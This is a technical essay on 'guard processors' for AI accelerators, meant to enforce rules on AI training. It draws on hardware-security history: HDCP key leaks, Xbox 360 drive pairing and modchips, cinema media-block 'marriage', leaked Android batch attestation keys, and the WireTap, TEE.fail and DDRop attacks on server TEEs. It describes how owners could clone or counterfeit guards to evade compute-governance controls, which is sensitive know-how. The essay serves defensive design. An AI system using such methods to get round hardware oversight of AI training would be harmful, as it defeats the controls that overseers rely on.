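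Splitting the key makes it harder for one insider or one government to misuse it. In the RSA example, two organizations could hold the exponents 3 and 4, which add up to the secret exponent 7. To certify device 5, the first computes 5^3 mod 33 = 26 and the second computes 5^4 mod 33 = 31. Multiplying the results gives 26 × 31 mod 33 = 14, the same signature as before, though neither organization had the whole key. More elaborate versions need only some of the holders, such as four out of six, so no single holder can halt production by refusing to sign or losing its share.

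The accelerator receives one ordinary signature and needs no extra circuits. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar rule for firmware updates, and it would make sense to apply it to certificates too. The rule works only if each holder independently checks that the guards exist. If every holder signs whatever list the factory sends, a thief needs to corrupt only the factory.

Public logs can expose false certificates that get past these controls. Websites have used them since the DigiNotar affair, and Google's Chrome browser has required them for new certificates since 2018. Guard makers would publish every certificate in a log that nobody can edit without detection, and accelerators would reject any guard whose certificate was missing from it. A thief would then have to add each counterfeit's certificate to the log, and an inspector could notice that it listed more guards than the factory had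 built.

An accelerator can check the log offline. The log's operator hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that its certificate is in a log of a million, a guard needs 20 of the intermediate hashes, or 640 bytes, which the factory can store in it along with the signed final hash. A dishonest operator could prepare a second log for the thief's accelerators, so several rival parties should have to sign the final hash. A log wouldn't detect clones, because a clone's certificate is genuine and already in it.

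A log would also make recovery from a theft much easier. The stolen provisioning key does not reveal the keys inside genuine guards, so the makers could revoke the stolen key and use a new one to certify every guard logged before the theft. Honest owners would have to install a new certificate, but nobody would have to open an enclosure. HDCP 1's authority could not have done this, because anyone with the leaked matrix could compute every device's private key.

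## Console disc drives and cinema projectors, devices paired by key

HDCP let every licensed device connect to every other, so one set of invented credentials worked everywhere. Pairing is meant to confine a stolen key to one device. Microsoft paired each Xbox 360 console with its disc drive by giving them their own secret key. Cinemas pair a projector with the module that decrypts films, but rely mostly on a person to supervise the installation.

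### The Xbox 360's disc drive

The Xbox 360's drive tests whether a disc is an original and reports the result to the console, which cannot examine the disc directly. The console therefore depends on the drive much as an accelerator depends on its guard processor. An owner who wanted to play copied games needed a drive that reported every disc as an original.

Every original Xbox held the same secret, so extracting it from one console was enough for all of them. The Xbox 360, released in 2005, uses a different key for each pair of console and drive. A replacement drive must carry the original drive's key, according to RetroSix Wiki's repair guide *Re-key DVD Drive (Xbox 360)*.

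The key identified the drive but not the firmware running on it. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, the console's security was very tight, but Microsoft made one critical error by buying off-the-shelf drives with unencrypted firmware. By 2006, people were installing altered firmware that kept the drive's key and reported copied discs as originals. Like the floppy drive of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, the console's drive was a small computer that its owner could reprogram. *Copy Protection Wars*, a 2007 set of slides from the security company Cryptography Research, covers both drives.

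Owners could also copy the key into a different drive, which made that drive a clone. The console and the drive held the same secret, so an attacker could take it from whichever was easier to read.

If the key had been derived partly from the firmware, as the H100's is, an attacker would have had to extract the correct key first and build it into the altered firmware.

A false drive let the console's owner play copies of real games, but not modified games or homemade software, because the console itself checked Microsoft's signature on every game's code. A false guard would let its owner do more, because in the flexHEG designs the guard alone enforces the rules.

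Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (*SoK: A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*, 2024) attribute console "modchips", added chips that defeat copy protection, to implementation errors and security architecture. They criticize researchers who cite modchips as a reason to inspect circuit boards more closely. Console disc drives support their argument, since an altered drive could be the original hardware with nothing added.

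### Banning modified consoles

Microsoft blocked some other attacks on the Xbox 360 with software updates, but GamesIndustry.biz reported that hackers seemed to stay ahead of the company's attempts to stop copied games. Microsoft also banned modified consoles from Xbox Live, its online gaming service.

Microsoft warned users in November 2008 and carried out a large round of bans a year later. It told The Register only that it had removed "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members (*Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, 2009). Unnamed sources in MCV's *Xbox pirate ban hits headlines* put the number between 600,000 and one million, or 3% to 5%. Kotaku's *Xbox Live Bannings Upwards of 1 Million* traces the higher figure to the magazine InformationWeek, and EFF noted that Microsoft had rejected that figure without giving another.

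The bans applied to consoles as well as user accounts, but they only stopped online play, so a banned console could still play copied discs offline. EFF saw so many banned consoles for sale on eBay and Craigslist that it thought the total must be large. GamesIndustry.biz reported that one round of bans also affected innocent users.

Because of pairing, people had to repeat the modification for every console, and they did so hundreds of thousands of times if the press estimates are roughly right. The maker of an AI accelerator could copy Microsoft's response by withholding updates and support, but a data center can train a model without the maker's online services.

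Microsoft designed its next console, the Xbox One, to depend less on other components. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) explains that its main chip treats all data from the hard drive, flash storage and even working memory as untrustworthy. By then, the console had been on the market for nearly six years and nobody had cracked it to enable piracy. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier) reports a successful attack more than a decade after the console's release, in which briefly disturbing the chip's voltage made it skip security steps. An equivalent design for an accelerator would put the guard on the same silicon, as Davidad suggests.

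### A signed identity that other disks could copy

The Xbox 360 also checked whether its hard disk was a genuine Microsoft part. Eaton Works' *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine* (2023) describes a record on the disk that the console compares with three pieces of text reported by the disk's firmware. Microsoft signed the record with a key only it has, so nobody else could write a valid record for a new disk.

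But a free program could make some ordinary disks report the identity of a genuine one, so that the genuine disk's signed record matched them too. The signature prevented counterfeits but not clones, because the disk had no secret key to prove that the identity was its own. A guard with a certificate but no secret device key would be just as easy to copy.

### Marrying a media block to a projector

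Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), a consortium that the major Hollywood studios formed in 2002, writes the security rules for cinemas. The details here come from version 1.3 of DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification*, published in June 2018. DCI has published several revisions since, including version 1.4.2 in June 2022.

Films arrive at the cinema encrypted. A sealed module called a media block decrypts them and passes the picture to the projector. If the media block is outside the projector, it encrypts the picture again before sending it over the cable. It generates a new link key for each showing and gives the key only to an approved decryption module attached to the projector. This arrangement closely resembles the lighter flexHEG design.

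The studios worry more about a false projector that records the film than about a false media block. Each film's keys are encrypted for a specific media block, so an impostor without that block's secret key cannot decrypt the film. By contrast, an accelerator's owner already has the data, so a false guard only has to open the links.

The media block and the projector's decryption module exchange certificates, but the exchange cannot show that the equipment is physically connected to the projector it identifies. DCI solves this with a "marriage", in which a person inspects the projector for tampering and supervises the connection. A battery-backed circuit then monitors the connection continuously, even with the power off. If the connection breaks, the equipment will not decrypt films again until somebody repeats the marriage. Cinepedia's *Media Block* explains that the marriage protects the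 unencrypted picture on its way into the projector.

Marriage requires someone to be at the projector. The *HFR Upgrade Manual* (2016) for one cinema server describes a procedure in which the system first checks the tamper switches, and someone then has to press a button on the projector's circuit board within 30 seconds. Doremi Labs' *Doremi ShowVault / IMB User Manual* says the projector displays an error after a media block is replaced, and gives the marriage procedure for clearing it.

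Breaking a marriage does not erase either device's permanent identity key, so routine maintenance is cheap. Opening the media block erases its secrets, and the manufacturer then has to supervise the repair and issue a new key pair and certificate. A guard could use the same two levels of response, so that a loose cable would lead to an inspection rather than the loss of an expensive device.

DCI summarizes its approach as "control lightly, audit tightly". Media blocks keep at least a year of logs, which record each marriage and the person responsible. That person can work for the cinema, and DCI relies on cinemas to inspect projectors for physical damage. Trusting cinemas this way is reasonable because they depend on the studios for their films. But a guard processor restrains the accelerator's owner, so somebody independent of the owner would have to supervise pairing and inspection.

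### Trusted-device lists

The studios decide for each film which equipment may play it. They use a key delivery message, a format defined by the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers (SMPTE, 2017). The process has four steps.

1. The distributor encrypts the film's keys with the public key of one media block.
2. It adds the dates between which the keys are valid and a list of trusted devices, each identified by a hash of its certificate.
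3. It signs the message, so that nobody can change the dates or the list without detection.
4. The media block decrypts the keys, checks that the projector and any link decryption module are on the list, and plays the film.

If distributors learn that a projector is compromised, they can leave it off the list for the next film without sending a revocation notice. A cinema that refuses new messages receives no new films, whereas the owner of an HDCP device benefits from never receiving a new revocation list. Owners of accelerators that stopped working without a fresh signed list would, like the cinema, lose out by refusing updates.

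The dates are useful only if the cinema can't change the clock much. DCI requires the manufacturer to set the media block's clock to within one second of the correct time. The cinema may adjust it by at most six minutes a year, and its battery must last at least five years. An accelerator with such a clock could enforce expiry dates without contacting anyone.

DCI also allows a showing that starts before the keys expire to continue for up to six hours after they expire, and a network failure does not interrupt a film in progress. An accelerator scheme might need similar allowances for long training runs, and owners would try to exploit them.

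The lists also need upkeep, because a film may not play if an entry is out of date. Cinepedia's *Trusted Device List & Workflow* says that studios and their service companies maintain separate databases, which combine manufacturers' certificates with information from cinemas about where each device is installed. MovieLabs, the studios' joint research company, has promoted a single worldwide registry. DCI also lets a studio skip the list and trust any projection equipment that authenticates successfully, which saves work but means the studio can no longer exclude a particular device.

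Pirates can avoid all of these checks by filming the screen. Media blocks therefore hide marks in the picture and sound that identify the place and time of the showing. In 2019 Chinese police announced they had arrested members of a film-piracy group that used cloned cinema servers. It is unclear how the group obtained the servers' secrets. A clone with a genuine media block's key could use any message sent to the original, and removing the original from the distributors' databases would stop both from playing future films.

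### Three ways to pair a guard with an accelerator

The makers of an accelerator could pair it with a guard in three main ways.

To pair two chips with a shared secret, the factory writes the same key into both, as in SPDM's pre-shared-key mode. The Xbox 360 and its disc drive share a key this way, and key ladders in television receivers also depend on secrets stored at both ends.

When pairing uses a fixed public key, the guard generates its own key pair and the factory permanently writes the public key into the accelerator. The accelerator accepts only signatures that match that key.

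A joint certificate is a statement, signed by the factory, that a particular guard's public key belongs with a particular accelerator. The accelerator stores its own identity and the public half of the provisioning key, and checks the certificate and the guard's answer to a challenge. Similarly, in DCI, a projector and media block that cannot be separated share a single certificate.

| What the attacker obtains | Shared secret | Fixed public key | Joint certificate |
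|---|---|---|---|
| One guard's secret key | A clone works on one accelerator | A clone works on one accelerator | A clone works on one accelerator |
| Everything stored in one accelerator | A clone works on that accelerator | No false guard | No false guard |
| The provisioning key | No false guard if every secret is random and the factory kept no copies; otherwise false guards work on every accelerator | No false guard | Counterfeits work on every accelerator |

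For the shared secret, the provisioning key in the last row is a master secret from which the factory derives each pair's secret. The factory can conveniently recreate any pair's secret, but so can anyone who steals the master secret. Even if the factory uses random secrets instead, it has to delete its copies, and it would be hard to convince a rival state that it had.

The RSA example from HDCP 2 shows why a fixed public key stops counterfeits. Suppose the guard's public key has modulus 33 and exponent 3, and its secret exponent is 7. The accelerator stores the public key and sends the challenge 5. The genuine guard returns 5^7 mod 33 = 14, and the accelerator computes 14^3 mod 33 = 5, which matches the challenge.

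A counterfeit has its own key pair, say the modulus 55, the public exponent 3 and the secret exponent 27. It returns 5^27 mod 55 = 25. This signature is valid under the counterfeit's own public key, since 25^3 mod 55 = 5, and someone with a stolen provisioning key could issue a valid certificate for that public key. But the accelerator ignores certificates and checks the signature with its stored key. It computes 25^3 mod 33 = 16, which is not 5, and rejects the counterfeit.

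A clone has the genuine guard's secret exponent, 7, so it returns 14, as the genuine guard would, and the accelerator accepts the clone. No choice of public key can prevent this, because the accelerator tests only whether the other side can use the matching secret.

The makers also have to stop an attacker from replacing the fixed public key. They could store a 256-bit hash of the key in fuses that change permanently from 0 to 1. A typical hash has about 128 ones. An attacker who could blow more fuses would still need a key pair whose hash had a 1 everywhere the original did, and each attempt would have about a 1 in 2^128 chance of producing one.

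The factory needs to set the fuses before an accelerator leaves, because a thief could otherwise write a false guard's key into it. The factory would therefore need the guards' public keys before it finished the accelerators, and it would have to keep each pair together through assembly. A joint certificate is easier to manage because the factory can issue it after assembly without changing the accelerator, but that flexibility also makes the provisioning key valuable to a thief.

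A fixed public key seems the best of the three, but the owner could still clone guards one at a time. If each clone took an hour, an owner with 10,000 accelerators would need about five person-years. Pairing would therefore deter such an owner only if opening the enclosure and extracting the key were slow, expensive or likely to ruin the accelerator.

### Replacing a failed guard

A paired accelerator is useless if its guard fails. If each accelerator has its own guard and 1% of guards fail each year, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would lose about three guards a week. If the guard's key depends on its enclosure, as in one flexHEG design, opening the enclosure for any repair would also require a new key and a new pairing.

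The simplest policy would be to replace the accelerator along with its guard. DCI likewise requires the whole secured system to be replaced when a module fails in projection equipment that lacks the marriage functions. At $30,000 per accelerator, the 160 failures in the example would cost $4.8 million a year, or 1% of what the cluster's accelerators cost. For a high-stakes international agreement, that might be an acceptable price for making pairings impossible to change.

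Xbox 360 repairers instead copy the old drive's key into the new drive, which requires the same access to the key that someone modifying the console needs. If repairers could copy a guard's key, its owner could do the same and make clones.

The makers could also store the public keys of two guards in each accelerator and keep the second guard in a secure warehouse as a spare. Nobody would need a signing key to authorize the replacement, but the makers would have to build twice as many guards and protect a warehouse full of devices that accelerators already trust. DCI has each media block carry a second, unpublished identity for future use, but both identities are in the same module, so the second would not help if the hardware failed.

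An accelerator can accept an unlimited number of replacement guards only if somebody can change its pairing. A re-pairing authority could sign a message containing the accelerator's identity, the new guard's public key and a random number that the accelerator has just generated. The accelerator would check the signature and replace its stored key. The random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old message to restore a guard that had since been cloned.

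But anyone who stole the authority's signing key could sign the same message for a counterfeit. The accelerator would then be as vulnerable as one that used joint certificates, and the makers would lose the main advantage of a fixed public key. The re-pairing key is also harder to protect than a provisioning key, because the authority needs it for the life of the accelerators, even after the factory stops making guards.

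Splitting the key among several organizations, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for firmware updates, would also help. Each organization could insist on receiving the failed guard before it signed. A jump in a cluster's replacement requests, from the usual three a week to hundreds, would also attract attention. Requiring someone to press a button inside the enclosure, as on a cinema projector, would stop a thief who had only remote access, but it would not stop the accelerator's owner.

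None of these precautions would stop someone who had stolen the complete key and could sign in private. Inspectors could still detect an unapproved pairing, because the accelerator is genuine. It could keep a permanent count of its re-pairings. When an inspector sent a random number, the accelerator could sign the count and its current guard's public key with its own device key. A false guard could block this report but not forge it. The inspector would then compare the report with the authority's records to find any pairing that the authority had not approved. A cloned guard would pass this inspection, because the accelerator would report the original guard's public key.

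## Android attestation keys, shared batches that leaked

Pairing needs a separate key for every device, but for years Android manufacturers installed the same attestation key in a large batch of phones so that nobody could use the key to track a particular owner. Some of these batch keys leaked, and software with a leaked key could pass as a certified phone. Google could revoke the key, but that also affected every honest owner in the batch. Google is now replacing batch keys with a separate key for each phone.

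### How a phone proves where a key is

A bank may want its app to use a secret key that a thief cannot copy off the phone. The app can ask for a key in secure hardware, which is either an isolated part of the main processor or a separate security chip. In early versions of Android, the bank had no reliable way to check that the key was really there. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation to provide this check, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, and Android 8.0 made it mandatory for manufacturers.

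1. The bank's server sends the app a fresh random number, and the app asks the secure hardware for a new key pair.
2. The secure hardware creates the pair and prepares a certificate. This contains the new public key, the random number, the type of hardware that holds the secret key, the app's identity, and whether the phone started with unmodified software.
3. The secure hardware signs the certificate with its attestation key.
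4. The server checks the chain of certificates up to Google's root, makes sure that Google has not revoked any of them, and compares the details with what it expects.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to check a phone's certificate on the phone itself, because a compromised phone could approve its own certificate. An accelerator that checked its guard processor would do so in the owner's building, so it would need checking logic that the owner could not alter.

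Some older phones have no secure hardware for attestation. They produce a certificate in the same format, signed with a key that anyone can read in Android's public source code. A server that doesn't check the root would accept this certificate from any computer, so an emulator would not need a stolen key. Such mistakes do happen, and *Breaking Chains* (Black Hat, 2025) reported numerous flaws in one implementation of Android key attestation.

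Most apps don't request attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested it for only 0.98% of the keys they created. An earlier scan of 112,886 apps, from January 2021, found five that used it. Google could require manufacturers to build attestation into phones, but it left each app's developer to decide whether to check it, much as SPDM leaves that decision to the accelerator's maker.

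### One key for 100,000 phones

If every phone signed with its own permanent attestation key, two companies could compare certificates and discover that they had the same customer. Android's compatibility rules therefore required manufacturers to share each key among enough phones that it could not identify any single phone.

The often-quoted minimum of 100,000 phones per key is slightly too strict a reading of the rule. A copy of the rule in Unplugged's *Keys and credentials* gives that number as "one way" to comply. A manufacturer that made fewer than 100,000 phones of one version could put the same key in all of them, and one that made more could use a different key for each 100,000.

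Batch keys would suit guard processors badly because they would hide clones among the thousands of genuine devices that share the same key. An operator might still like them because they would also hide which guards it used in which cluster.

A serial number would not solve this if the guards still shared the key that signed it. *Scrappy* (2023), which proposes a way to limit how often one device can use an online service, relies on signed serial numbers from Android phones. It infers from Android's documentation that many phones share the signing key. If so, anyone who extracted the key from one phone could sign serial numbers for phones that did not exist. If guards shared a batch key in the same way, one copy of it would be enough to make counterfeits as well as clones.

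### How the keys leaked

Google supplied the batch keys, and manufacturers installed them at the factory. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a company that develops software for checking attestations, explains how some of these keys leaked. Manufacturers often stored the key in a file called a keybox, encrypted so that only one phone's secure hardware could open it, which made a copy useless on any other phone.

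But the tools for developing new phones also accepted unencrypted keyboxes. If a manufacturer or supplier used one outside controlled testing, anyone who obtained the file had the key, without needing a laboratory or any skill at opening chips. Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes in phones on sale, but it has no practical way to test every model automatically and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits. Testers of guard processors would face the same difficulty, because a guard with a carelessly handled key behaves the same as one with a well-protected key.

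Anyone with the leaked key could sign false statements that another key was held in certified hardware, on a phone with unmodified software. A similar leak from a guard processor would make it possible to build an emulator of the guard. A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys are most useful to people who have modified their own phones and want apps to keep accepting them, and poorly suited to large malware campaigns, which would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that criminals also use leaked keys to defeat online identity checks. Licel sells a product that detects this.

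Secure hardware can also fail without a leak at the factory. *Trust Dies in Darkness* describes an attack that extracted protected keys from Samsung phones by exploiting a flaw in how the secure hardware encrypted them. The flaw affected about 100 million phones, and exploiting it also made it possible to bypass a login that depended on one of these keys. The attack did not extract a batch attestation key, but an affected phone could truthfully attest that a key was in secure hardware while an attacker was copying it.

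### Finding and revoking a leaked key

Google publishes a list of attestation keys that services should no longer accept. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) introduced it to replace an older system that had proved too inflexible. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended and gives a reason, such as a stolen key or a software flaw. Suspension would let guard makers block a suspect batch while they investigated and reinstate it if the suspicion was wrong.

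Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations from phones in use, searching social media and other public sites, and taking reports from security researchers. It usually revokes a key within several days of finding the leak. According to reports from people who modify phones, cited by A-SIT Plus, a traded key often lasts between a few days and two weeks, which means many buyers pay for one that Google has already revoked or soon will. Some sellers claim their "VIP" keys last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises readers to doubt this.

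Licel says it sees misuse of a leaked key two months earlier on average, which apparently means two months before Google revokes the key. This does not necessarily contradict Google, which counts from the day it discovers a leak. None of these figures covers undiscovered leaks.

If a state kept a copied guard key to itself, the most relevant of Google's methods would be analysing attestations, for example to spot one key being used in too many places. Inspectors would have to collect the attestations from isolated data centers.

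Revocation stops every copy of a batch key at once. An attacker cannot get around it by generating another identity, as he could with HDCP's master matrix, because all his copies depend on the same certificate. The legitimate phones in the batch also depend on that certificate. After revocation they can still make calls and run most apps, but services that require attestation may reject them. An accelerator whose guard lost its certificate would stop working altogether.

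Google considers how many phones would be affected when deciding how quickly to revoke a key. It usually waits if it can first give those phones new keys securely. A widely shared key is therefore more valuable to a thief, since it may stay valid for longer. Makers of guards would face the same pressure to delay revocation, especially if most of the accelerators it would strand belonged to a state that had done nothing wrong.

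### A separate key for each phone

Google's replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, is a six-step process that creates the secret keys inside the phone and certifies them over the internet. In *Upgrading Android Attestation*, Bires (2022) gave two reasons for the change: phones could recover after a compromise, and factories would no longer have to look after secret attestation keys.

1. The phone's secure hardware creates a permanent key pair that is unique to the phone. The secret half never leaves the hardware.
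2. The factory reads out the public half and registers it with Google.
3. When the phone first goes online, its secure hardware creates a supply of temporary attestation keys. It signs a request for certificates with the permanent key.
4. Google's server checks that the permanent key is registered, then issues certificates for the temporary keys.
5. The phone gives each app a different temporary key, so that companies cannot match their customers by comparing certificates.
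6. The certificates soon expire, and the phone requests new ones.

Bires said the certificates would generally be valid for up to two months. By August 2026 phones were replacing their temporary keys every 14 days, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026). Google can stop issuing certificates to a single compromised phone or to phones running software known to be unsafe. Android's code, in a copy hosted by e Foundation, includes an error message for a phone that needs an upgrade before it can attest again.

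The permanent key could still let Google track a phone, so Google divides the server's work. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes how. The phone protects its list of temporary keys with a one-time secret and signs that secret with its permanent key. One part of the server identifies the phone and passes on the secret, but has no access to the temporary keys. Another part uses the secret to check the list and issues the certificates without receiving the phone's identity.

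A guard authority could use the same method to certify guards without learning which ones worked together. But if an inspector later found a false guard with one of these certificates, nobody could easily tell whose permanent key the attacker had copied. It would probably be better to keep a record linking each certificate to its permanent key, perhaps encrypted so that several parties are needed to open it.

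The new system removes the shared secret that used to leak from factories, but someone at a factory could still register a public key that does not belong to a genuine phone. Android recommends that manufacturers upload the phones' public keys immediately, but also lets them sign the keys instead, which gives them a secret signing key to protect again. It also plans to have the maker of the phone's main chip register or certify each key separately from the phone's manufacturer. A similar rule for guards would prevent an insider at one company from registering a counterfeit alone.

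An attacker who extracted a permanent key could make a clone that requested its own certificates. Each certificate includes a rough count of how many Google has issued to the phone in the last 30 days, and the Android Open Source Project suggests treating an extremely high count as a sign of abuse. But the attacker could keep the count normal by requesting one certificate and copying it, along with its temporary secret key, into any number of clones. So short-lived certificates do not replace pairing, which would still confine those clones to one accelerator.

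### The change of root in 2026

The transition has been slower than Google planned. Bires expected Remote Key Provisioning to be mandatory from Android 13. For Android 15, one current Google document describes support as required and another describes it as optional. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only the new system.

Google also changed the root certificate for these phones in 2026. It asked developers to add the new root to their software by January, began using it in February, and planned for all phones with remote provisioning to use only the new root by April 10. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms the switch took place. Google also plans a root key that could withstand attacks by quantum computers.

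Older phones with factory-installed keys cannot move to the new root, so services that still accept them must trust both roots and keep checking for leaked batch keys. The current certificate for the old root does not expire until 2042. An early generation of guards could create a similar problem, because data centers might keep using its keys for years after the makers adopt something better.

Developers can add a root by updating their servers, but an accelerator with a root public key in permanent memory cannot change it. Makers could therefore store two root public keys in every accelerator and keep the second secret key unused in a different vault. If someone stole the first secret key, the makers could use the second to certify all the genuine guards again. They would also need a way to make accelerators stop accepting the first root.

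### What revocation would cost the owners of guards

Suppose 1,000,000 guards are split evenly among ten provisioning keys. If someone steals one key and the makers revoke it, 100,000 genuine guards cannot pass attestation until the makers certify them again.

If each guard controls one $30,000 accelerator with a useful life of five years, an idle accelerator loses about $16 in value a day. All 100,000 together would lose about $1.6 million a day, or $11.5 million a week, not counting the value of the work they could have done.

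With more provisioning keys, each theft would strand fewer guards, but there would be more keys to steal. In the table, each key is assumed to have a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others.

| Provisioning keys | Guards stranded when makers revoke one | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% |
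| 1,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The average number of stranded guards is 10,000 a year in every row. With more keys, leaks are more frequent but each one strands fewer guards. Using more keys also helps counterfeiters, because any one of the provisioning keys can fool an accelerator that accepts them all. With 100 keys, there would probably be at least one period each year when a thief could make counterfeits for every unpaired accelerator. If the makers kept all the keys in the same vault, a single thief might take them all, and splitting the guards among several keys would achieve nothing.

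Phones with a leaked batch key need a new secret, but guards with their own device keys would need only new certificates. Certificates for 100,000 guards, at about 1 kilobyte each, would take up about 100 megabytes, which somebody could carry into an isolated data center on a memory stick.

The makers could avoid most of the interruption by giving each guard two certificates at the factory, signed with different provisioning keys. An accelerator would accept either one. If thieves took one of the ten keys, the makers could revoke it immediately, because every genuine guard would still have a working certificate. Ten keys can form 45 pairs, so if thieves took two keys, only guards with exactly that pair would lose both certificates. That would be about 22,000 guards if the makers use all the pairs equally. This would cost very little, though the two keys in a pair would need to be kept in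 different places.

An accelerator paired with its guard by a fixed public key would not need these certificates to recognize the guard, so revoking a provisioning key would not interrupt their connection. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, recommends something similar for phones. After an app's service has recognized a phone, it can require the same phone each time. The service then depends on the security of that phone's hardware rather than on every manufacturer keeping its keys secret. Guards in a cluster would still need a way to recognize one another, such as certificates or the lookup tables in the flexHEG proposal.

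### Short-lived certificates in an isolated data center

A short-lived certificate expires even if the owner blocks every revocation notice, as long as the accelerator has a reliable clock. But honest owners then depend on a steady supply of new certificates.

Even phones with an internet connection sometimes run out of certified keys. Messeri's Android code change *KeyStore* lists three possible causes: the phone has only just gone online, it has used up its supply before the next one arrives, or the server refuses to issue more. The app then has to try again later. A missed delivery of keys to an isolated data center could be more serious than a failed login, because it could stop thousands of accelerators in the middle of a training run.

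Android has had to compromise for devices that check certificates without a connection. Chan, in *Store certificate revocation status locally*, describes a policy that lets such a device skip the revocation list in three cases:

- Every certificate in the chain is less than 32 days old.
- The last certificate in the chain is less than 32 days old, and the others are less than 72 days old.
- The device has checked every certificate against the list in the past 30 days and found none revoked.

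An isolated accelerator could follow a similar policy, but it would accept some revoked guards for a month or two, depending on how often somebody can bring in new certificates.

| Certificate lifetime | Deliveries needed each year | Longest a copied key could work after the authority stops renewing it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 14 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 30 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days |
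| 1 year | 1 | 1 year |

These schedules leave no time for a late delivery. Certificates that last 30 days but arrive every 14 would give a courier about two weeks of slack. The makers should not deliver a year's worth of future-dated certificates at once, because anyone who copied the guard's keys could use those certificates too, and the authority could not stop them by refusing renewals.

The visits are a bigger burden than the amount of data, because the operator has to let someone carry files into a building it deliberately cut off and carry the guards' requests out.

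A certificate lifetime of about 90 days seems the most practical for an isolated cluster, since the flexHEG reports mention compulsory updates around every three months. But three months is also long enough to complete a large training run with false guards. Even if the authority discovered the stolen key before the run began, a certificate issued the day before the discovery could keep the false guard working until the end.

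## Attestation keys extracted from server processors in 2025 and 2026

Some of Android's batch keys leaked because manufacturers or suppliers mishandled a file. A careful factory can prevent that, but whoever owns the device may still be able to extract its key. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from working Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Each key identified only one processor, yet online services accepted statements that the researchers signed with it on other machines.

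### What the processors attest

Confidential computing on server processors relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas where the processor encrypts memory and blocks access by the cloud provider's software. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process, and its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, as *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) explains. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. With all three, the processor signs a statement identifying the software the protected area started with and the firmware the processor runs. The customer checks this statement before sending any secrets.

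An Intel processor uses two keys for attestation. Intel issues a certificate for the first, called the "provisioning certification key". This key certifies the second key, which signs the attestation statements. An Intel service supplies the certificates and lists the ones that Intel has revoked.

The name "provisioning certification key" is misleading because the key belongs to one processor and cannot certify any other. It corresponds to a guard processor's device key, not to the provisioning key at a guard factory. A thief who copies it can clone that processor and sign any statement in its name, but cannot create valid identities for new processors. AMD also gives each processor its own signing key, and lets cloud companies install their own keys.

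### WireTap and TEE.fail

These processors keep most of their protected data, encrypted, in ordinary memory modules outside the chip. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a major cause of the recent attacks. Someone who watches the memory traffic can notice repetitions and sometimes deduce a secret from them. This requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an accelerator's owner would have both.

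In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that worked on Intel SGX servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek put the cost of the second-hand equipment at less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that extracting the key took 45 minutes.

The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. Secret Network's test network accepted a forged statement, admitted their machine and sent it the secret "consensus seed". A guard's situation is closer to that of these networks than to that of a commercial cloud, because strangers could run the networks' servers at home and the networks relied on attestation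 to stop them from cheating.

A month later, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack to TDX and to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of watching a server's memory at about $170,000, but they did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted the provisioning certification key from a processor that Intel rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. According to the Ritual employee's essay, this took about 15 minutes, and a forged TDX statement with nonsensical software measurements still passed at the highest level.

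Researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. This exposed the customer's secrets but not the processor's own attestation key.

Chuang and colleagues then tried their Intel key on several systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to stop its server operators from exploiting what they see. With a forged statement, an operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The demonstration used a test instance, so no users lost money. They attacked Secret Network more directly, taking one server's private key from memory and using it to obtain the network's master key, which did not require the attestation key.

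TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's accelerators, although nobody extracted an NVIDIA key. The researchers used dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines, and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running with no protection. This was a relay, like Parno's cuckoo attack, with a forged Intel statement to make the NVIDIA attestation appear to come from the same computer. The customer had relied on the CPU to show that the attested GPU was the one doing the work.

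### DDRop and false statements without a stolen key

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described an attack that makes a TDX processor sign a false statement with its own key. The parts cost $159, excluding labor and development. An attacker needs one brief visit to install a small circuit board on the server's memory, and does the rest in software. The board can stop new data from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The processor can't detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly.

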